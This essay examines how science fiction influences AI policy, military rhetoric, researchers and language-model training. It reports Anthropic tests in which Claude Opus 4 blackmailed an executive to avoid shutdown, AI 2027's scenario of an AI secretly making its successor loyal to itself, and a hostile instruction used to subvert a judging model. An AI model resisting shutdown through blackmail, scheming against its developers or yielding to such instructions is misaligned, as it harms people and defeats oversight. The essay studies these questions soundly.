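Forty years after Reagan's question, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* during a weekend at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. The same day, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report quoting Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden. Reed said that "if he hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the president "saw plenty more to worry about".

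Two days later, another article in Fortune (2023) said that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Reed hadn't said that. He assumed Biden was probably worried already, and the first report placed the film after briefings from scientists, including a Nobel laureate in physics.

The dates also count against the stronger claim. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presents the order as building on earlier work, including voluntary commitments from 15 companies. Seven of those companies had made their commitments by 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas. Biden's staff would almost certainly have produced an order even if he had not seen the film. This is much less certain for Reagan's directive, because the working groups came after the president's question. Neither document lasted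 in its original form, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Terminators in the Pentagon

Military officials have used *The Terminator* for years to talk about weapons that choose their own targets. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, described the "Terminator conundrum", the problem of machines that can decide to kill before people have agreed on rules for them. He wondered how anybody would know what was in such a machine's mind, a worry close to the film's story, and concluded that people needed to debate the problem soon.

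Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, used the same image differently when he asked what the United States would do "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make faster decisions, even bad ones. Reynolds points out that this encourages people to imagine that "they" have Terminators and "we" do not. The natural response is to build some. In the film, Americans build Skynet to protect themselves and it attacks them along with everyone else, so taking the film as a reason to hurry reverses its lesson.

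Reynolds calls such references "rhetorical repertoires", ready-made ways for officials to explain what is at stake. His main complaint is that they leave out the duller work for which armies were already using AI, such as sorting intelligence, analysing data and helping officers to choose targets. In 2023 the software company Palantir claimed that Ukraine was using its products for targeting, which leads to deaths without involving anything like a Terminator.

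Israel's use of AI in Gaza is a later example. An intelligence officer who had used Lavender, one of Israel's systems, told the Associated Press that it scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who remarked that Skynet was here and had a pleasant name. The Israeli military says that its analysts and senior officers examine each target independently. The most important question about Lavender is whether they do so carefully enough. The comparison with Skynet hides that question, because no human analysts review Skynet's targets.

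Science fiction can also hinder officials who want more AI. John Shanahan, an Air Force general, told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". David Benson, who taught strategy at an Air Force school, made a broader complaint in *AI in Fiction and the Future of War* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022). Fictional AI is nearly all-powerful, he argued, and an AI aeroplane that goes wrong in fiction hunts people down instead of just crashing. He thought such portrayals led enthusiasts to expect too much and overlook software that could already do office work, and led frightened people to forget that all machines fail and that armies manage the risk.

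Benson also noticed that audiences stop thinking of a machine as AI once it has a face and friends. Few people would name R2-D2 if asked for a famous AI, so the villains come to represent AI as a whole. His warning about ordinary malfunctions still applies, but his contrast between clairvoyant computers in stories and real ones that could identify a photograph of a dog has become badly outdated since 2022.

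This evidence doesn't show that films have changed a weapons programme. Reynolds relies on a few quotations and claims only that science fiction seems to orient "at least" some officials. Selva and Work may have formed their views from briefings and chosen *The Terminator* afterwards because everyone would understand it.

### The charge that doomsday fears distract

Reynolds, Benson and Pistilli suspect that people who worry about the machines in films neglect the harm AI is already doing. Many experts share this suspicion. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, participants said that stories about superintelligence were important but might distract people from pressing current issues. One said that vivid scenarios are easy to talk about but aren't necessarily where the greatest risk lies. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes,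 told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The charge is partly a claim about psychology, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three reading groups saw similar prose.

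Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study asked for all three ratings. If doomsday stories distract people from present harms, participants who had read them should have rated those harms lower.

| Rating | Study | Effect of the doomsday headlines | Significant after correction? |
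|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many, a few will seem to succeed by luck, so the results need a statistical correction. The doomsday headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but on a ten-point version of that question the increase was not statistically significant after the correction. The headlines did not reliably make people less worried about anything else. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes,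 and thought the present harms were more likely.

In the paper's second study, people who had read about doomsday rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower, as the critics predicted, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study was larger and found no such drop, so the earlier one was probably due to chance. Hoes put the conclusion cautiously in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

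The experiments are weak evidence about films. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, while *The Terminator* lasts nearly two hours and people remember it for decades. The participants also answered straight away, so the experiments would have missed a slow shift of attention. And participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas a newspaper editor has one front page and a minister has a limited number of officials. Either may have to neglect a danger they still care about to deal with another.

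The critics mostly worry about editors and ministers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have obscured harms that researchers have already documented. Testing this claim would require tracking budgets and staff. The critics would have evidence if a regulator moved investigators from discrimination cases to catastrophic risk after a wave of alarming news.

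The examples of Biden and Reagan are weak evidence for the opposite view. Press coverage of Biden's order discussed a fictional rogue AI that sinks submarines, but in its summary, the White House promised to protect privacy and civil rights and to stand up for consumers and workers, as well as to set safety standards. After Reagan watched a film about the end of the world and asked about it, his officials wrote a policy on a problem they already had.

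## How stories reach AI researchers and the systems they build

The people who build AI also read novels and watch films, and they have more direct control over it than a president does. Stories can also reach AI systems directly, through their training data. Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of text, including a century of fiction about machines that turn on their makers.

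### What AI researchers read

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They concluded that literature plays a part in what the researchers study, why they entered the field, and how they bond with colleagues, explain their work, think about its ethics, and picture the societies it might lead to.

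*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly modest examples. One researcher said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team want a cooler interface but had not given them their ideas. Another had gone into robotics because of Isaac Asimov's stories about the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. A third, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, had learned about human behaviour from Agatha Christie. One large research centre had named two common rooms after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint to read them.

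Dillon doubts the popular idea that engineers build what novelists invent. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a radio magazine in 1945, though people often credit his fiction. One of his novels did inspire Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying, and failing, to design a lift into space.

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their work a pilot study, and twenty volunteers from one country can't show how common any of this is. People who agree to talk about their reading probably read more than their colleagues. They may also credit a favourite book with a decision they would have made anyway. The influence need not come from science fiction, either. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work.

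Published papers contain fewer traces of science fiction. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched the main proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, for the phrase "science fiction" and its variants. These terms appeared in 83 of the 5,812 papers published up to 2017. In 31 of those, the mention was incidental, as when a study participant said where she would look for children's books. Only 21 papers named a particular work or author.

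That comes to less than half of one percent, but the search would have missed any paper that mentioned HAL without calling it science fiction. Academic papers are also a poor place to look for evidence of what inspired researchers, because reviewers expect them to cite earlier research but don't require them to cite films. More than a third of the 83 papers dated from the last three years the search covered, though the conference had also grown by then.

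### Fiction as something to build

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the film had been prophetic about how people would use AI. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a quick, playful conversation aloud, and Altman posted the single word "her" online.

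One of the voices, called Sky, reminded many listeners of Johansson. She said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system and that she had refused. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice was another actress's natural speaking voice. The *Washington Post* saw documents indicating that the company had hired this actress before Altman approached Johansson.

Apple released Siri two years before *Her* came out, so the film can't have given OpenAI the idea of a talking assistant. But Altman's request to Johansson suggests that he wanted the product to resemble Samantha, who is warm and a little flirtatious. A product designer can copy that manner without copying what Samantha does later in the film, when she admits that she is talking to thousands of other people and in love with hundreds of them, and then leaves.

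Critics of technology companies repeat a joke that the comedy writer Alex Blechman made in November 2021. In it, a novelist invents something called the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Less than two weeks before the joke, Facebook had renamed itself Meta after the metaverse, a word from Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992). In that novel, people escape into a virtual world from an America that companies and gangs have divided among themselves.

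The joke works because the imaginary novel has its message in the title. The message of a real novel is often harder to identify. Several technology billionaires admire Banks's Culture novels, which describe a society without scarcity where benevolent AIs do most of the governing. An essay in Nautilus criticizes these readers for ignoring the allegory. Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, although Banks's utopia has no room for powerful billionaires. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* also blames the novels, arguing that they make authoritarian politics look legitimate as an exception to the normal rules. If that is right, Musk may not have misread Banks. Anyone who accuses a company of building what a novel warned against therefore has to establish what the warning was.

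It can also be hard to tell whether the fiction or the technology came first. The gestures Tom Cruise uses to control a computer in *Minority Report* (2002) are a standard example of fiction that engineers made real. But John Underkoffler, who demonstrated a working version in 2010, had advised the filmmakers, drawing on his own earlier research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Fiction as a set of test cases

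Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known rules for machines in fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two laws.

Isaac Asimov first spelled out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942), in which two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. They give the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect on him. The Third Law has a stronger effect than usual because Speedy was expensive and his makers strengthened it. At a certain distance from a danger near the selenium pool, the two laws balance. Speedy circles the pool, talking nonsense, until one of the engineers walks into danger himself and the First Law overrides everything else.

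Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and he thought engineers would give robots safeguards as they do other tools. His laws of robotics were those safeguards, but perfect ones would have left him with no plots, and he acknowledged that the ambiguities in the laws kept giving him new plots. The common claim that he wrote the laws to fail is therefore half right. The stories are more useful to an engineer than the laws because each describes a situation in which a sensible rule gives a bad result.

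In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani had a language model list 824 works, mostly fiction but including 95 scientific books, and recall the moments when a machine made an important decision. For each moment, the model described the situation, the decision and some alternatives, which produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. The model also wrote rules that would have prevented the bad decisions.

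Three people then judged the answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator*. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the same answers, sometimes with a set of rules to apply. They also tried a hostile instruction to swap good and bad. The main results cover the 189 answers on which the human judges all agreed.

| Who or what decided | Agreement with the human judges | Agreement under the hostile instruction |
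|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | Does not apply |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws after one revision by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules from science fiction after ten revisions | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Asimov's laws did surprisingly well. One revised version got the highest score in the normal test but was much easier to subvert than the original. The set of rules that best withstood the hostile instruction was more than 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that long, specific rules leave a model less room to reinterpret what is good.

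The comparison with fictional machines is less impressive than it looks. Writers choose moments when a machine does something terrible, so the score of 21.2% mostly reflects what makes a good plot, a "good-story bias" that the researchers acknowledge. Gemini also had an easier job than HAL, because it judged answers and did not have to act on them. Rules made the job easier still, because whether an answer breaks a rule is a clearer question than whether it is desirable. The model that recalled the plots also sometimes got them wrong. For example, it said Skynet's motive was to protect the planet, when in the film Skynet is protecting itself.

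Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips until it has turned the whole Earth into them. Gemini judged this outcome wrong, and Sermanet and colleagues infer that any machine intelligent enough to take over the world would probably have the common sense not to misread its instructions so badly. That is a large conclusion to draw from these small tests, and Bostrom's machine need not misread anything. It could understand that people don't want to become paperclips and still have no reason to stop. Anthropic has since published reasoning in which one of its models identified a plan as possible blackmail and went ahead because "the stakes are high".

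The researchers also had a model sort the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works. It attributed 14.8% to misread instructions, 11.9% to conflicting goals and only 5.1% to self-preservation. If those labels are accurate, machines that fight for survival are less typical of the genre than the most famous films suggest.

### Fiction as a form for forecasts

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three other colleagues. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. By the autumn of 2027 the company's AI system Agent-4 is doing most of its research and secretly trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, the race with China continues, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone.

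AI 2027 differs from a novel in how it was written, according to its authors. They worked out one period, asked what would most likely follow, and continued until they reached an end, then threw the draft away and started again. They say they were not aiming at a particular ending. They ran about 25 role-playing exercises, collected comments from more than a hundred people and published separate papers giving the reasoning behind their main estimates. They also argue that telling the whole story helps find mistakes, because forecasters notice questions they could skip in a general statement.

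That account applies to the ending in which nearly everyone dies. They wrote the other ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from similar premises. This is reasonable, but novelists choose endings the same way.

Critics have faulted both the story and the mathematics. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. A physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model behind the dates and found that one of its growth curves reached infinity within a few years from almost any starting point. He objected to attaching a weak model to a short story and presenting the result as rigorous research, though not to science fiction about AI, which he had written himself. The authors accepted some of his corrections but defended their general approach.

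He objects to the reasons for the forecast as well as its resemblance to fiction. The story form does have drawbacks, though. Besides the usual problem with added detail, the title names one year, 2027, which readers will remember along with the story. The authors have since explained that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

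### Trying not to sound like a film

Researchers who write nonfiction about dangerous AI often try to make their writing sound as little like a story as possible. Some of the people Dillon interviewed said they had to know films such as *The Terminator* to explain to the public why their own work was nothing like them.

The habit affects technical writing as well. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which helped make the subject respectable among engineers. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended harmful behaviour, and their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. They said that discussing such accidents did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

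The change of vocabulary helped because an engineer can test whether a robot avoids vases, but not whether it will end civilisation. But the word "accident" covers both, so a reader of the paper could easily miss that some of its authors also worried about the end of civilisation.

Amodei went on to run Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that people who discuss radical futures often adopt too much of a science fiction tone, which leads others to take them less seriously. He avoided the usual term "artificial general intelligence" partly because of its science fiction baggage and wrote "powerful AI" instead. Yet he took his title from a 1967 poem about computers that watch over a contented world, and near the end he used one of Banks's Culture novels to describe the good society he hoped for.

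Researchers' own accounts show that they expect to lose something when their work sounds like a science fiction film, though nobody seems to have measured what they lose. This expectation gives them a reason to leave out or soften the scenarios that worry them most, so a reader can't judge how worried they are from how dull their prose is.

### Stories as training data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model millions of times to better predict the next piece of text. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to turn the result into a helpful assistant. After pretraining alone, a model will continue a passage about an AI the way such passages usually continue in its training text. If the AIs in that text mostly lie and scheme, the model is more likely to write AI characters that do the same. Some of that tendency may survive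 post-training.

Alex Turner named this idea "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay. It applies to any text that describes AI behaving badly, including novels, film summaries, news reports, and the papers in which safety researchers explain how an AI might deceive them. The claim that science fiction in particular is to blame is narrower and much harder to test.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues carried out what they call the first controlled study of the general idea. They compared language models trained on text with different content about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

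1. They took a baseline model trained on ordinary web text.
2. They trained a second model on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, including characters such as HAL. The filter flagged about 9% of the material.
3. They had other language models write nearly 15 million documents about AIs in difficult situations. In about half the AI behaves badly, and in the rest it considers behaving badly and decides against it. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction passages and film plots, among others.
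4. They trained further models on ordinary text with one kind of document or the other added, making up about 1% of the total.
5. They gave every model 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice.

One question, taken from *AI 2027*, was whether the model, in the position of Agent-4, would make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

The researchers wrote the added documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of harmful choices. For the last column, the models had been through the same post-training and the researchers had told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

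| Text about AI in training | Matching questions | Held-back questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the most reliable effect, which extended to the held-back questions and lasted through post-training. The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret. When spread throughout training, they made the model slightly worse on the matching questions and no worse on the others, and after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. The harm persisted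 only when they added the bad examples late.

The baseline model's difficulty with multiple-choice questions, rather than anything it picked up from stories, may also explain some of the drop from 45% to 31% when text about AI was removed. Guessing would produce the harmful choice half the time, so the baseline model, at 45%, did little better than chance. It also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. The researchers asked each question in both orders, so this tendency pushes the average towards 50%.

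None of these comparisons isolates fiction. The filter removed technical papers as well as stories about HAL, and the added documents mixed story passages with mock research. Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, but only with virtuous machines. They added 5,219 old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast artificial companion, and, separately, 28,872 stories about a good being known only by an invented symbol. Both did much worse than the documents written to match the test. The researchers think that stories may devote too many words to scenery and other characters, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply a lesson from Huck's story to a decision about its own successor.

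If training on stories about good behavior changes a model so little, stories about bad behavior may not change it much either. This inference is uncertain because the novels dealt with everyday kindness, while many films about AI deal with exactly the situations in the test. Still, it counts against the assumption that fiction has an especially strong influence on models.

The study also has ordinary limitations. The team had the resources for only one training run per mixture, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Adding the good examples also lowered the models' scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

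### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic has made the best-known claim about fiction and real models. In 2025, its researchers let models read and send emails at an invented company. The models learned that an executive was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. The third possibility, which they favour, is that the safety training left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas the test let the model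 act on its own. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, and that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

Several results fit this account. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests its safety training had become tied to a character called Claude and had less effect when the model played other AIs. The researchers then trained models on invented stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. The stories did not mention blackmail, but the models behaved better in tests where they could blackmail someone. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to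 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles difficult conversations calmly reduced bad behaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

These experiments show that fiction can improve a model, but they don't show that fiction had made it behave badly. The same researchers got an even better result without stories, by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. A small set of these conversations reduced harmful behaviour from 22% to about 1% across three tests. That result doesn't prove that a shortage of good advice caused the blackmail, and the same reasoning applies to stories.

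A model could also have learned to blackmail from accounts of people doing it in crime novels, court reports and history books, so it doesn't need HAL as an example. The reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote gives yet another motive. The model had the goal of serving American interests, it could not do so after it was shut down, and so it set out to prevent the shutdown, as Steve Omohundro's argument would predict. The text alone can't show whether the model worked this out from the situation or repeated what people like Omohundro had written.

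The claim grew stronger as it spread. The technical post says "most likely" and discusses science fiction as part of a hypothesis. On social media, Anthropic said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include much besides fiction, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), reported that the company thought it had found the reason in fictional stories online. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) narrowed the source to one genre. In October 2026 Silicon Canals published a correction because it had presented science fiction as a proven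 cause.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, never resorted to blackmail in the test. But Silicon Canals points out that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test. The experiments with stories avoid this problem because they used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the scenario. However, they depend on the company's own models, data and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues call for other laboratories to repeat the experiments.

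To find out whether fiction is responsible, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different versions of the same text. One version would be complete, one would leave out stories about hostile machines, and one would keep those stories but leave out technical writing about AI risk. A fourth would leave out an equal amount of crime fiction without machines. Each version would need several training runs and a test in which the model can act. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Anthropic has done this.

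### A story that helps to cause what it depicts

If such an experiment found an effect, it would create an unusual problem for the reflection view. People who use that view to dismiss worries about AI treat *The Terminator* as a film about 1984. But a model trained decades later on summaries of the film could pick up a tendency from it, whatever James Cameron intended.

An allegory might influence a language model through its literal story rather than its intended meaning. A theatregoer in 1921 could watch the robots of *R.U.R.* kill their employers and think about factory workers. Pretraining includes no instruction to read the play that way. It trains a model to predict which words follow others, and the play links the word "robot" with a massacre. A capable model can explain that Čapek's robots stand for workers, because critics have often said so. It is an open question whether that knowledge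 makes any difference when someone tells the model that it is a robot.

If the films can help to produce the behaviour they depict, then their existence is some evidence of danger, even if no screenwriter knew anything about computers, because making them somewhat increased the danger. A frightening story could both reduce the danger, by alarming the people who build language models, as David Brin would hope, and increase it, by giving the models an example to follow.

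This is a poor reason for novelists to stop writing about dangerous machines. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, and the good examples worked even in models trained on all the usual stories. Some people have already begun writing fiction to provide such examples. A group called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs.

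Stories could also explain only part of what goes wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed focused mostly on how their test would be scored, a goal that few if any well-known films give their machines. That focus more likely came from training that rewards high scores than from stories about Skynet.
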